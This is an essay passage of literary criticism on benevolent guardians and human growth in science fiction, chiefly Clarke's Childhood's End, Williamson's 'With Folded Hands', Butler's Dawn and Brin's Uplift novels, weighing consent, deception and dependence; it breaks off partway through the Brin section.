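# Kind guardians and human growth in the novels of Clarke, Brin and Banks

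## What is a benevolent guardian, and which stories test the idea?

Science fiction often places human beings alongside far more capable minds. In many of these stories, the stronger party is an enemy that people try to escape or defeat. In a smaller group, it means well and is good at caring for people. Wars stop, nobody goes hungry, and people live more comfortably than they could have managed alone. These stories raise two questions that invasion stories don't. Is anything still missing from the lives of people who are cared for this well? If so, does the being that cares for them have a duty to supply it?

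Arthur C. Clarke explored what the weaker party might lack under a kind guardian in his novel *Childhood's End* (1953), as did David Brin in his six Uplift novels (1980 to 1998) and Iain M. Banks in his Culture novels (1987 to 2012). One possibility is growth, meaning the chance for the weaker party to become more capable, perhaps until it equals its guardian. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, has argued from Banks's novels that superior minds diminish the people beside them even when they are kind. He called this loss the "amputation of destiny".

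### Parents, owners and guardians

A guardian is a being or group that looks after others, its charges, and has far greater abilities than they do and power over their lives. It is benevolent if it wants its charges to do well, whether or not it understands what that would mean for them.

Parents and pet owners are both guardians of a sort. Both provide food and shelter, pay for the doctor or the vet, and overrule the one in their care when they think it necessary, and both may love the child or animal a great deal. But a parent who succeeds raises an adult who can argue back, move out and perhaps one day look after the parent, while an owner who succeeds has a healthy, contented pet.

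Custody is the kind of care an owner gives. It protects and provides for its charges but leaves their abilities roughly where they were. Uplift means deliberately raising the mental abilities of another being or species. (With a capital letter, it is the title of Brin's series.) Parity means that the charges have become their guardian's equals in ability. Uplift need not lead to parity, since a guardian could raise an animal to speech and stop there.

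The comparison has a weak point, which gives the novels much of their interest. A child grows up by itself if it has food, company and time, while a dog stays a dog whatever its owner does, and nobody blames the owner for that. But a guardian in science fiction may well be able to make its charges far more intelligent, and leaving them as they are is then a choice that someone could question.

The fiction and its criticism compare humans to both pets and children. In Clarke's *Childhood's End*, the chief alien, Karellen, refers to humans as beloved pets, as Samuelson (1973) points out in an essay of the same title. In *A few notes on The Culture*, an essay on his invented society, Banks describes the status of humans aboard its starships as "somewhere between passengers, pets and parasites". The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Clarke, Arthur C* describes the humanity of Clarke's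 fiction as a child reaching out to a universe that may respond like a godlike parent, or with indifference.

Parents can also turn care into custody without meaning to. The American writer Jack Williamson spent his first three years on a remote ranch in Mexico, in a house with scorpions on its mud floor. His mother, frightened for him, kept him in a crib past the age when he needed to get out and crawl. Williamson told McCaffery (1991), in *An Interview with Jack Williamson*, that the experience left him with a "deep seated distrust of benevolent protection". The danger was real and he did not doubt that his mother loved him, but he called the experience a psychological trap because he could not hate the people who were frustrating him.

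### The three bodies of work

The endings of these novels matter to the question, so what follows gives them away.

Clarke published a short story, "Guardian Angel", in 1950, expanded it into *Childhood's End* three years later, and revised the novel in 1990. In the novel, alien ships appear over the world's great cities. Their crews, whom people name the Overlords, bring decades of peace and plenty. They reveal only late in the book that they serve the Overmind, a vast collective mind, and have come to watch over humanity until its children are ready to join it. The children join, the human species dies out, and the Overlords, who can never follow, leave. Clarke prefaced the paperback with a note that the opinions in the book were not the author's, which Samuelson calls cryptic.

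Brin's series consists of *Sundiver* (1980), *Startide Rising* (1983), *The Uplift War* (1987) and a trilogy made up of *Brightness Reef* (1995), *Infinity's Shore* (1996) and *Heaven's Reach* (1998). In these novels a thinking species, the patron, uplifts an unthinking one, the client, by altering its genes until it can think. The client must then serve the patron under an indenture that typically lasts 100,000 years. Humans fit badly into this order because they have no known patron, which makes them what the novels call a "wolfling" species, and because they have already uplifted chimpanzees and dolphins, as The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Brin, David* explains. Brin therefore makes humans guardians, whereas Clarke made them only charges.

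Banks's Culture series runs from *Consider Phlebas* (1987) to *The Hydrogen Sonata* (2012). The Culture is a galactic society of humans and machines, without money, laws or want, in which superintelligent machines called Minds run the ships and habitats. Its trillions of humans descend from seven or eight humanoid species, and most live for more than three centuries. A branch called Contact deals with other civilisations and has a covert arm called Special Circumstances. The Minds thus act as guardians to the humans who live with them, and the Culture as a whole acts as a guardian to the less advanced societies it meets.

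### Five questions for a guardian

Guardians in fiction differ in so many respects that it helps to put the same questions to each.

1. What does the guardian provide? Safety and material comfort are the usual gifts, but knowledge, company and new abilities also count.
2. What does it forbid or withhold? Charges will notice a ban. They may never notice a science that nobody taught them.
3. May the charges become its equals? There is a difference between a guardian that cannot raise them so far, one that will not, and one whose charges could rise and mostly prefer not to.
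4. Did the charges consent, and do they know the guardian's purpose? Agreement to a false description of the arrangement is worth little.
5. Whose ends does the guardian serve? It may act for its charges, for itself, or for some third party that the charges have never met.

A guardian can do well on some of these and badly on others, as older and rival stories show. In *Children of the Lens*, which E. E. Smith began to serialise in 1947, a wise elder species called the Arisians has bred humans over generations to produce five children with powers that the Arisians do not fully understand. The children reach parity with their guardians and go beyond it, but the Arisians want them as weapons in their own war. In the television series *Star Trek*, the Prime Directive forbids starship crews to interfere in the natural development of other civilisations, which rules out guardianship almost entirely.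 Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) also has a Prime Directive, but it is nearly the opposite, requiring robots to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. The robots carry it out so thoroughly that people have nothing left to do. In Octavia Butler's *Dawn* (1987), an alien species called the Oankali rescues the survivors of a nuclear war and offers them a restored Earth. In return, humans must interbreed with their rescuers, so the next generation will no longer be human in the old sense.

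Williamson's robots, which call themselves humanoids, do well on provision and apparently on motive. They offer free trials and display their purpose on a plate on each robot's chest. In the Astounding Science Fiction text (1947), one of them tells Underhill, a struggling dealer in an older kind of robot, that humanoids are incapable of any crime and exist only to increase human safety and happiness. It also wants him to sign over his property and calls the document a legal formality. When he refuses, it tells him he has no choice because human enterprise "is no longer necessary". Humans will also have to give up driving, which the humanoids consider much too dangerous for them.

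The humanoids do not try to improve anyone's abilities. A robot politely explains to Underhill that a single great brain directs all the humanoids and that their senses are sharper than a human's, and concludes only that people should stop exerting themselves. The humanoids perform brain surgery on people who cannot adjust. Their inventor, Sledge, who has spent decades trying to undo what he made, comes out of the operation with no memory of his past and says he is happy. Consent no longer means anything at that point, because the humanoids can produce it by surgery.

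Butler's Oankali, in *Dawn*, are harder to classify. The Fantasy Hive's *dawn by octavia e butler book review* (2021) reads the novel as a play on two stock plots, the malevolent invasion and the benevolent rescue of *Childhood's End*, and finds that the Oankali fit neither. They have not come to consume humanity, and they care about gaining its trust and consent. *Octavia Butler's Dawn in the #MeToo Era* (2022) offers a less comfortable reading, discussing the novel alongside research showing that most people did not understand that an assault can occur when someone is unable to consent, as well as when someone refuses.

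These two readings are compatible. Lilith Iyapo, the central character, wakes aboard the ship of her rescuers, the Oankali, after the destruction of her world, with nowhere else to go. The Oankali may sincerely want her agreement and still be unable to get a very meaningful one, because they control everything she would need in order to refuse. They also have a strong interest in her answer, since they live by what they call gene trades and describe advancing their species in this way as a biological imperative. Butler's humans could gain something like parity for their descendants through a merger that many of them would regard as extinction.

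### Kindness as the thing under test

Readers can treat all of these stories as thought experiments, which are imagined cases built to isolate one factor and see what difference it makes. A chemist tests one ingredient by holding the rest of the mixture steady. Where nobody can arrange the real world that way, a writer can stipulate the conditions and ask what follows, or what a reasonable person would judge.

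Imagining a kind guardian makes it possible to judge dependence separately from theft and violence. Conquerors and colonial governments have often described themselves as guardians of the people they ruled, but they generally took land or labour as well, and many were brutal. There are therefore several possible grounds for objecting to their rule, and these can seldom be separated in the historical cases. If something still seems wrong with a ruler that takes nothing, hurts nobody and governs extremely well, then part of the trouble in those cases was dependence itself. If the arrangement seems fine, the trouble was the robbery and the violence.

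Williamson told McCaffery that he could only write a story by starting from an abstract idea, and that plot and characters came afterwards. "With Folded Hands" grew out of an unfinished piece about an astronaut whose robot companion was plainly better suited to space than he was. In his notes, Williamson wrote that the theme was that the perfect machine would prove perfectly destructive. Isaac Asimov had stated his Three Laws of Robotics, which bind robots to protect and obey people, in a 1942 story. According to the Libertarian Futurist Society's *Robots, liberty and the tyranny of "benevolence"*, Williamson looked at Asimov's benevolent robots from a different angle instead of returning to the older theme of the hostile robot.

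Novels isolate the factor they test less cleanly than a philosopher's example would. Williamson's humanoids use force. The Oankali want something from the people they save, and so do Brin's patrons, who require a very long term of service. Samuelson stresses that Clarke's Overlords repeatedly deceive humanity about their appearance and mission. A reader who finishes one of these books feeling that something has gone wrong may be reacting to the coercion, the lying or the profit, and might not object to an honest guardian that asked for nothing. The questions about consent and about whose ends the guardian serves are meant to identify these other causes.

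Life within the Culture comes closest to a clean test of the idea. According to Banks, its ships do not need humans to run them, and nothing and nobody in the Culture is exploited, so the Minds have no obvious material motive for keeping people around. He also wrote that people hate to feel exploited, "but they also hate to feel useless", and he counted the balance between freedom and the need to contribute among the most important problems in running a stable society.

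In fiction, too, the person who sets up the experiment decides how it comes out. Williamson had put the verdict in his notes for "With Folded Hands" before he wrote the story. When he turned it into a novel, *The Humanoids*, his editor, John W. Campbell, steered him towards a different ending, in which human psychic powers would defeat the machines. Williamson meant the ending to be tragic, but showed it through the eyes of people whom the humanoids had brainwashed into thinking they were happy. He told McCaffery that perhaps fifty newspapers reviewed the book and that no two reviewers read the ending the same way.

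## Do the Overlords in Childhood's End raise humanity or end it?

Clarke's Overlords are far gentler than Williamson's humanoids. They don't operate on anyone's brain, they let people work, travel and take up dangerous sports, and most of humanity is grateful to them for decades. Yet by the end of *Childhood's End* no human being is left alive and the Earth is gone. Clarke presents this as a fulfilment, and critics have argued since the early 1970s about whether to read it that way.

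### Rule from behind a screen

In the 1953 text, the United States and the Soviet Union are weeks away from launching rival rockets to the Moon when the alien ships appear. Konrad Schneider, who runs the Soviet programme, feels despair for the first time in his life, while his American rival, Reinhold Hoffmann, feels no regret that thirty years of work have become pointless. For the 1990 edition, Clarke replaced the race with a joint expedition to Mars, as Cox-Strong notes in *Utopian Wasteland*. In both versions, the Overlords arrive just as humans are about to reach another world by their own efforts.

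On the sixth day Karellen, the Overlords' Supervisor for Earth, speaks on every radio frequency and takes charge of international affairs. One of the great powers fires a thermonuclear missile at a ship, to no effect, and Karellen ignores the attack. He leaves the world's governments in place and gives his orders through Rikki Stormgren, the Finnish Secretary-General of the United Nations, who travels to the flagship, where Karellen speaks to him from behind a screen.

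The Overlords seldom need force. In Clarke's future South Africa, a black government discriminates against the white minority. When it refuses to stop, the Overlords block out the sun over Cape Town, and the government gives way the next day. At a bullfight, they make everyone in the arena feel the bull's pain when it is first wounded.

Stormgren defends this regime to Alexander Wainwright, leader of a protest movement called the Freedom League, by pointing to the security, peace and prosperity it has brought. Wainwright concedes all of it but replies that the Overlords have taken people's liberty. He accepts a united world but objects to outsiders imposing it. When other opponents kidnap Stormgren, he challenges them to name one thing the Overlords have done that turned out badly, and they can't.

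Even Stormgren dislikes the Overlords' refusal to show themselves. Karellen promises to appear in fifty years, once people have grown used to him. He keeps the promise and emerges from his ship with a human child on each arm. He has leathery wings, little horns and a barbed tail, and only a few people faint. Ships had hung over the world's capitals for a lifetime, but all except Karellen's were illusions, and by then he has stopped projecting them.

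One rule never relaxes. Humans may not travel in space because, as Karellen puts it, "the stars are not for Man".

### The Golden Age

Clarke calls the following decades a Golden Age. Robot factories make ordinary necessities almost free, and people work for luxuries or not at all. Crime nearly disappears. Everyone can read and speak English, and education lasts so long that Jan Rodricks, one of the main characters, still has several years of college ahead of him at twenty-seven. Most religions collapse after the Overlords provide a device for viewing the past, which lets believers see what their prophets were really like. Merritt Abrash wrote in 1989, in a remark Cox-Strong quotes, that this society meets many of the criteria of an ideal one in the secular Western tradition, although he called his article "Utopia Subverted".

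Clarke's narrator adds, in a passage quoted on the website Head Butler, that there was no evidence of any improvement in human intelligence, though everybody could at last make full use of what brain they had. As unusually good custodians, the Overlords remove the poverty, ignorance and fear that keep people from using their abilities, but they leave the abilities themselves unchanged.

Science fares badly under the Overlords. There are plenty of technologists but few people doing original research, because it seems futile to spend a lifetime on secrets that the Overlords have probably known for ages. People can only assume this, since the Overlords have handed over selected technologies and kept the rest of their knowledge to themselves. Humanity gives up its own research because it believes the Overlords have already done it, but it doesn't receive their findings.

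Clarke gives a different reason for the decline of art. He writes that creative art has virtually ended because strife and conflict have ended, so the world has many performers but has produced no outstanding new work for generations. If he is right that art depends on conflict, a lasting peace would have the same effect whoever arranged it, and the Overlords' superiority has little to do with the decline. One of Clarke's characters blames distraction instead. He complains that radio and television put out some five hundred hours of material every day, that the average person watches for three, and that people are turning into "passive sponges". Hank Greely, a law professor, points out in Stanford Law School's *BioSci Fi* that Americans later watched well over three hours a day without the peace, prosperity or twenty-hour working week of Clarke's world.

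Sport goes the other way. It takes up nearly a quarter of all human activity, and the professional sportsman has died out because there are too many brilliant amateurs. People have evidently kept their appetite for effort and taken it to places where no Overlord competes with them. Clarke does not remark on the contrast with science, but it suggests that comfort alone is not what ruined the scientists. (How real people behave beside a superior is a matter for evidence, of which he had very little.)

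Clarke returned to the problem of comfort in *The City and the Stars* (1956), set in Diaspar, a city whose machines satisfy every wish. In *The Unity of Childhood's End*, Huntington (1974) identifies a paradox in the novel: the more completely technology succeeds, the less people need the curiosity and daring that produced it. Diaspar's Central Computer never obstructs the boy who wants to leave, and it helps him once he learns to use it. Clarke still describes the inhabitants as sick, so he must think that people can lose something important even when nobody takes it from them.

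### Two attempts to escape

A group of artists and thinkers tries to bring effort back into life by founding a colony, New Athens, on an island. They hope to build a stable, independent culture with its own artistic traditions. Applicants take psychological tests, and anyone who dislikes the life may leave. George and Jean Greggson move there with their children, and Jean wonders how she will manage in a kitchen after years of dialling "Food Central" and eating five minutes later. Huntington takes this joke to mean that luxury has made people too soft to face cooking, but also that there is something false about sophisticated people playing at hardship, like Marie Antoinette dressed as a shepherdess.

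Critics give several reasons for the colony's failure. Samuelson observes that the colonists do not believe that what they make has any real value. *From Utopian Visions to Dystopian Revelations in Arthur C. Clarke's Childhood's End* (Çakır and Karaduman, 2025) calls the colony artificial and exclusive because it takes only a chosen few, and argues that it stagnates just as the world outside does. An Overlord inspector calls the colony an interesting experiment that cannot affect the future.

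He is right, but because of the children growing up there, not the art. They are the most gifted on Earth, and the Overlords use the island as a convenient place to watch them begin to change. Once the parents understand that they have lost their children, the colonists use atomic weapons to set off the volcano beneath the island. Some leave beforehand, but most stay to die. Clarke stops the experiment before it can produce a result, so the fate of New Athens does little to show that people could not recover their creativity by making life harder for themselves.

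Jan Rodricks breaks the ban on space travel. At a party, an elaborate ouija board spells out a number that he recognises as an entry in a star catalogue, and the star lies in the direction the Overlords' supply ships take. He hides aboard one and travels forty light years to their home world. The Overlords show him a museum of objects from countless civilisations, including a single eye almost a hundred metres across. In the section on Earth, modern calculating machines stand beside Stone Age axes, and Jan wonders how well the Overlords understand the people they govern. Because the ships fly at close to the speed of light, about eighty years pass on Earth before he returns, and he has no one to tell that a human being can reach the stars.

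### What happens to the children

The change starts with Jeff Greggson, who dreams of alien planets. His father, George, asks Rashaverak, an Overlord who has been observing the family, what he and his wife, Jean, should do about their children. Rashaverak advises him to enjoy them while he can: "They will not be yours for long." Soon every child under about ten is changing. Karellen compares the process to crystals forming around the first nucleus in a saturated solution. The children can move objects with their minds, they lose interest in their parents, and their minds merge into one. The Overlords take them to a continent of their own.

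Karellen now tells the world about the Overmind, into which many races have already merged, and explains that the children are about to join it. No more human babies are born, and the adults live out their lives or kill themselves.

When Jan comes back, he watches pictures of the children dancing endlessly, naked and filthy, with faces emptier than those of the dead. The Overlords have analysed the pattern of the dance repeatedly and found no meaning in it. The children wipe out the trees, the grass and every animal around them in an instant, perhaps because the presence of other minds disturbed them. Later they interfere with the Moon's rotation. The Overlords decide it is no longer safe to stay and offer Jan a place on their ship. He chooses to remain, and radios them a description of the Earth turning transparent beneath him as the children draw off its substance to fuel the last stage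 of their growth.

This ending also explains why the Overlords' horns and wings match humanity's ancient image of the devil. Rashaverak tells Jan that the image was a premonition. Humanity somehow remembered its own end in advance, along with the Overlords who would be present at it.

### Midwives who cannot follow

One Overlord compares his people to midwives attending a difficult birth. The comparison is apt but sad, because the Overlords can never have such a birth themselves. Their minds are ten times, perhaps a hundred times, as powerful as human ones, but Jan comes to see that this makes no difference. The children reach the Overmind through telepathy and related powers, which, as Samuelson notes, the Overlords cannot have, so more of the intelligence they already possess would not help them follow. Karellen compares his race to a tribe that has always lived on a flat, dusty plain,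 looking at distant mountains it will never climb.

Clarke gives no biological reason for this limit. Huntington connects it with a pattern in Clarke's fiction, in which reason and technology take a species only so far and the next step comes as a gift from a higher being. A species can show through technical progress that it is fit to receive the gift, but it cannot earn it. The Overlords' powers of reason are fully developed, yet they have never received the gift. They obey the Overmind because they have no choice, and they use each assignment to study what they cannot become. This is partly why they want Jan's report.

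The children go from far below the Overlords to far above them without ever being their equals. Unlike a human midwife, the Overlords do not know what they have delivered or whether it is well. Karellen believes that the Overmind is trying to extend its powers and its awareness of the universe, but he admits that this is only a theory. He can tell the parents very little about the change itself.

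### Is this uplift?

The children in *Childhood's End* gain new abilities, but the Overlords do not uplift them. Uplift is something a guardian does on purpose, and the Overlords only keep the species alive and orderly until a change begins that they can neither cause nor share. If anyone uplifts the children, it is the Overmind. Whether the result counts as a benefit to humanity depends on whether people agreed to it, how much of them survived it, what the Overlords told them, and who gained.

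Nobody in the novel consents to humanity's transformation. The adults accept peace and plenty without knowing what will follow, and the children never choose at all, as Çakır and Karaduman stress. Children don't consent to puberty either, but it leaves a person who can remember childhood and decide whether growing up was worth it. The Overmind leaves no such person. In *What the Devil?*, published by the Society for UAP Studies, which studies unexplained sightings in the sky, the philosopher Michael Zimmerman argues that people learn the terms of the bargain only when it is over, after abundance has worn away their capacity to refuse it. But the failed missile suggests that they had no power to refuse even on the first day.

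It is harder to say what survives. Greely, in his essay for Stanford Law School, asks whether Clarke's children have gone through a metamorphosis, as a caterpillar does when it becomes a butterfly but remains the same animal, or are a new species born from the old one. He finds neither comparison very good, and thinks the least bad parallel may be periodical cicadas, which emerge from the ground and transform by the billion at almost the same time. Cicadas, however, then mate and start the cycle again. The parents become what he calls a "zombie species", which still has living members but no possible descendants of its own kind.

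Near the end, Clarke writes that the Overmind had drawn into itself everything the human race ever achieved, and that this was "not tragedy, but fulfilment". Huntington accepts something like this and holds that the Overmind conserves the human spirit even as it destroys it. Zimmerman, in his essay for the Society for UAP Studies, uses Ken Wilber's distinction between transcendence that includes the earlier stage and transcendence that deletes it, and places the Overmind in the second group. Elana Gomel, whose 2014 book Çakır and Karaduman quote, also calls the ending the negation of human history. The scenes support Zimmerman and Gomel. George and Jean watch their son's personality dissolve by the hour. The children recognise nobody, make nothing that anyone can understand and kill every living thing nearby without apparent feeling, and Jan finds them less human than the Overlords. Clarke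 states that humanity's achievements survive inside the Overmind but never shows one of them there.

The Overlords do worst on honesty. Samuelson sets out the successive stories they tell. They first say they came to stop humanity from destroying itself, and that it will never reach the stars. Later they say the Overmind sent them to oversee a metamorphosis, and later still they admit they have been studying it for their own purposes. But by then Jan has reached the stars, and the children are about to follow him. Even the name "Overlords", which humans invented, describes them poorly, since they are under orders themselves.

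Some of this deception is defensible. Candelaria observes in *The Overlord's Burden* that, given the terror everyone feels when Karellen appears, readers can only conclude that an earlier unveiling would have caused mass hysteria. Hiding a frightening face for fifty years did people little harm, but hiding the purpose of the visit is harder to defend, because people decided how to live and whether to have children without knowing it. When Karellen takes the children away, he explains that frightened crowds, and even their own parents, might have destroyed them. That is a good reason for secrecy if the metamorphosis must go ahead, but it also amounts to an admission that many parents would have tried to stop it had they known.

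The adults gain a long peace, which is a real benefit. The Overlords add to their observations. The Overmind gains the most, since it wants to grow and does so by absorbing other species. It is impossible to say whether the children gain, because by the time they have their new powers they no longer exist as separate individuals.

### A colonial policy

Karellen asks Stormgren to think of him as "only a civil servant" administering a colonial policy he had no hand in shaping. Candelaria takes him at his word and reads the novel as a parable about the British Empire, which had lost India six years before the book was published. Much in the novel supports this reading. Ruling through the United Nations resembles the British practice of indirect rule through local institutions. Karellen speaks perfect English and picks up a little Finnish to tease Stormgren. Stormgren compares Karellen's fondness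 for him to a man's affection for a devoted and intelligent dog, and counts it among the great satisfactions of his life. The narrator even likens human unease under the Overlords to a cultured Indian's feelings about the British Raj.

Candelaria argues that Clarke idealises the administrators. The Overlords are noble exiles who serve their subjects, as in Rudyard Kipling's poem "The White Man's Burden", while the subjects turn into savage and frightening children. Candelaria also finds racial prejudice in the details. The only government the Overlords coerce directly is a black African one, and the man who feels like a pygmy in their great city is Jan, who is of African descent. The second example seems weaker than the first. Clarke finished the last chapter in Atlanta, where he was discussing race with a friend from the civil rights movement, and he may have made Jan, the last human being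 and one of the bravest in the book, a black man as a mark of respect.

The imperial reading explains why a reader is likely to grieve for Karellen, the administrator, at the end. Clarke shows the children only from the outside and gives Karellen the final scene. But Candelaria's claim that everything the Overlords do is for humanity's benefit does not fit the plot very well, because they work for a distant power that takes every child and consumes the planet. Greely thinks the Raj is a less apt comparison than the colonization of America and Australia, where colonists sometimes removed indigenous children to European-style boarding schools, though he doubts that Clarke intended the parallel. Cox-Strong complains that Candelaria's account dwells on the rulers' troubled consciences and makes too little of what they did to the people they ruled.

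An Overlord also makes the comparison with India, in a passage that Stanford Law School reproduces. He says the British had no real motives for going there, only trivial ones such as trade and rivalry with other Europeans, and were never happy until they had got rid of the place. He boasts that the main difference is that his own people know exactly why they have come, yet he keeps the reason secret.

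### Growth or extinction?

The argument for growth starts with the danger humanity faced. Mark Hillegas, in *The Future as Nightmare* (1967), credited the Overlords with arriving just in time to stop people from turning the planet into a radioactive waste, and with raising them to undreamed-of levels of civilisation. Karellen later explains that the real danger lay in humanity's psychic powers, which were about to wake. Researchers into the paranormal were getting close to them, and few species survive that stage unaided. By his account, humanity could not safely continue as it was, and would either perish or see its children become part of something immensely greater.

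Huntington makes the best literary case for this view. He points out that destruction and progress go together throughout the book, beginning with a Moon rocket that will wreck the atoll it launches from. In his reading, the ending acknowledges everything lost in the change, which is why Clarke needs Jan there to witness it, but still presents the change as an advance. Pekşen (2021), in *Spiritual Growth in Arthur C. Clarke's Childhood's End*, goes further and treats every character, including the Overlords, as a child in a process of growth that never ends. That idea is consoling, but it is hard to reconcile with Karellen's belief that his own people have stopped growing.

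Cox-Strong uses the Golden Age itself to argue the opposite. A utopia, on this view, has to include the hope that things may yet improve, and the Overlords have fixed the end in advance. The comfortable decades are therefore a "holding pen", a wasteland that comes before the apocalypse instead of after it. Cox-Strong compares the novel with Liu Cixin's *The Three-Body Problem* (2008), in which humanity learns that a hostile fleet will arrive in about four hundred years. Liu's characters are in terrible danger, but they know it and can plan, build and hope, whereas nothing that Clarke's safe and contented people do will matter.

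The comparison shows what they lost through secrecy. Cox-Strong then goes too far by concluding that the Overlords are fundamentally malevolent. Karellen bears no ill will towards anyone and shows some real tenderness. He is a servant carrying out a policy he can't change, and the book would be much less disturbing if he were a villain.

Samuelson reads the novel as a critique of utopia, since peace and prosperity prove inadequate even when they work. He objects to what Clarke offers in their place. The reader is nearly forced to choose between the Overlords' way, which is individual, rational and shut out from the highest things, and the children's, which means giving up adult responsibility and dissolving into something like God. Samuelson points out that there are other possibilities. For instance, humans could have kept learning as themselves, with or without help. Huntington replies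 that the characters have no choice to make, because in Clarke's scheme a species must follow reason faithfully before it can hope to go beyond it. Huntington describes the scheme fairly, but Clarke devised it, so his reply doesn't answer Samuelson's objection.

Clarke's own comments don't help much. In a note at the front of the paperback, he disowned the book's opinions without naming any. He most likely meant the ban on travel to the stars, since he was chairman of the British Interplanetary Society when he wrote the book and spent much of his life urging people into space. Samuelson suspects that he was also uneasy about the choice between reason and mysticism. He probably didn't mean the psychic powers, which he still took a serious interest in at the time. He had also written two endings and hesitated between them.

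The Overlords took excellent care of the adults but never meant them to have a future. The children can be said to have grown only if what leaves the Earth is still in some sense Jeff Greggson and the others, and Clarke gives very little reason to think it is. The best remaining defence of the Overlords is that every alternative was worse. That may be true, but the only source for this claim is Karellen, who had more than once changed his account of why he came.

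## What do patrons owe the species they uplift in Brin's novels?

The Overlords could keep humanity alive but had no power to improve it. Brin's patrons routinely improve their clients, who must then serve them for 100,000 years. These guardians don't withhold growth, but it is far from obvious that so large a gift entitles them to anything in return, or that their duties end once the client can think.

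### From animal to patron

Many of Brin's aliens hold sacred a tradition that a species called the Progenitors began raising others to intelligence and then disappeared. The species they raised went on to raise more. In *The Uplift War*, the custom has lasted for perhaps three billion years and shapes relations throughout the Five Galaxies, as the aliens call their civilisation.

A would-be patron needs an animal with what the characters call Potential, enough natural intelligence to build on. Such animals take a very long time to evolve, so a bureaucracy called the Institute of Migration leaves whole planets empty for long periods. When it lets settlers back in, it expects them to protect any local creature that might one day be worth uplifting.

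The patron then alters the animals' genes and controls their breeding. According to EBSCO's *The Uplift Sequence by David Brin*, each generation in the human programme speaks, handles tools and gets on with humans a little better than the last. Clients advance through recognised stages, and outside examiners from the galactic institutes test their progress at ceremonies.

The indenture runs through this time and long afterwards, for about four thousand human generations. On his web page for *Sundiver*, Brin writes that the patron "owns" the client for this period (the quotation marks are his). The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction adds that the relationship softens over the millennia.

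When the term ends, the former client may settle planets without supervision and look for clients of its own. A species' formal name lists its patrons and then its clients. The human name, "a-Human ul-Chimpanzee ul-Dolphin", lists two clients but no patrons, an absence that many aliens find either shocking or unbelievable.

### Why a patron might keep its clients down

EBSCO describes uplift as both altruistic and "brutally practical". Patrons gain labour, allies, rank and a claim to territory. Because humans have two clients, the institutes have to grant them colonies, although most of these are planets that others have ruined.

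A decent alien could defend rewarding patrons with the indenture of the species they uplift. Changing a species over thousands of generations must take a great deal of work, and the individuals who begin it will never see the result. If patrons got nothing in return, many of them might not bother, and many thinking species would still be animals.

But the same rewards give a patron reasons to do the job badly. A patron profits most from a client that is clever enough to crew a ship but not confident enough to ask why it must. Since the patron controls the client's genes, it can breed for obedience as well as speech, and the client may be unable to tell which of its feelings were bred into it. A fixed term also gives the patron no reason to finish early. The institutes are supposed to prevent abuse, but they recruit their officials from the species they regulate, and those officials don't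 always stay neutral.

The Gubru, a birdlike people who invade the human colony of Garth, were once clients themselves. In the opening chapters of Brin's *The Uplift War*, a Gubru official rides to a great council while two servants from a client species, the Kwackoo, preen its feathers and grumble that it won't sit still. The official thinks of them as loyal creatures who may be allowed a little impertinence. Soon afterwards it listens with deep emotion as the council's president recites how the Gooksyu found the Gubru as half-animals and raised them to knowledge. The official never connects the two relationships. Patronage probably lasts partly because the clients who have most cause to object to it can look forward to having clients of their own.

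### A servant's revenge

The first novel, *Sundiver*, is a detective story about an impatient member of a client species. A scientific expedition based on Mercury flies specially built ships into the Sun's outer layers, where something seems to be alive. The aliens on the expedition include Bubbacub, a Pila who represents the Great Library on Earth, and his assistant, Culla, a Pring. The Pring are clients of the Pila. The Library stores the ancient knowledge on which nearly all galactic species rely.

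The solar creatures are real, but Culla fakes a threatening, human-shaped kind by projecting laser light from his eyes. Bubbacub is embarrassed that the Library has no record of such beings. He pretends to have spoken to them and driven them away, using a powder that blocks the ship's sensors. The human hero, Jacob Demwa, exposes him. This helps Culla, who has been trying to discredit Bubbacub as part of a campaign to free the Pring. When Demwa works out what Culla has done, Culla disables the ship so that it will fall into the Sun with everyone aboard, including himself, and the Pila will never learn of the plot.

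Culla's willingness to kill people who never harmed the Pring is hard to excuse. A chimpanzee scientist, himself a member of a client species, has already died in a sabotaged ship. But one can condemn Culla's methods and still think the Pring have a real grievance. Their patrons, the Pila, would presumably answer that without them there would be no thinking Pring to complain. That is true, but parents also bring a child into existence, feed it and pay for its schooling, and most people don't think this gives them a right to its labour for life, let alone the labour of its descendants. The Pring may well owe the Pila some gratitude, but it's hard to see how that could justify a hundred thousand years of service.

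Culla's behaviour also shows that a patron can learn little from a servant's good manners, because a client with no lawful way to object will tend to look content until it finds an illegal way to do so.

### The ruin of Garth

A patron might reply that releasing clients is dangerous, and point to the Bururalli. In Brin's novel, Robert Oneagle, the son of Garth's human leader, tells their story to Athaclena, the daughter of an alien ambassador.

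The Bururalli were quarrelsome meat-eaters when the Nahalli found them, and the Nahalli boasted that they had turned them into perfect galactic citizens. About fifty thousand years before the novel, just after their release from indenture, the Bururalli received Garth as a colony. They went mad and began killing every animal they could catch. When inspectors came about a century later, the Bururalli had given up advanced weapons and were hunting almost with tooth and claw. Only creatures small enough to burrow and hide had survived. The great clans sent a combined fleet and wiped the Bururalli out. The Nahalli lost their rank and became the clients of another species.

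Open Road Media's summary of *The Uplift War* says that the Bururalli "clearly weren't ready to run a planet", but Robert doesn't say that they were freed too early. They had been released on the normal terms, and the galactics blamed the Nahalli for negligence. If the release was premature, it was because the Bururalli couldn't yet manage on their own, not because it came ahead of schedule. A fixed term measures only how long a client has worked, and long service might even make a client less able to look after itself if its patron has made all the important decisions.

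The disaster on Garth is at least as strong an argument for closer supervision as for keeping clients, though patrons who wanted to keep theirs could always cite it. The Nahalli vouched for their own work, and nobody from the institutes checked on the newly freed Bururalli for about a hundred years. The Bururalli died for what the law treated as largely their patrons' failure. The galactics punished the Nahalli by making them clients, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that clients ought to be grateful for their position.

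### Dolphins with a starship

Brin's humans don't demand an indenture from their chimpanzees and dolphins. According to EBSCO, alien species despise humans for treating their clients as partners instead of slaves.

In *Startide Rising*, humans have given dolphins a starship, the *Streaker*, the first vessel ever placed under dolphin command. The uplifted dolphins, called neo-dolphins, have been a client species for at most two centuries. Under the usual galactic terms, they would have to serve about 99,800 more years. Two human agents, Gillian Baskin and Tom Orley, advise their captain, Creideiki. The crew finds an ancient derelict fleet that may have belonged to the Progenitors, and several alien armadas chase the ship to an ocean planet, where it hides underwater for repairs.

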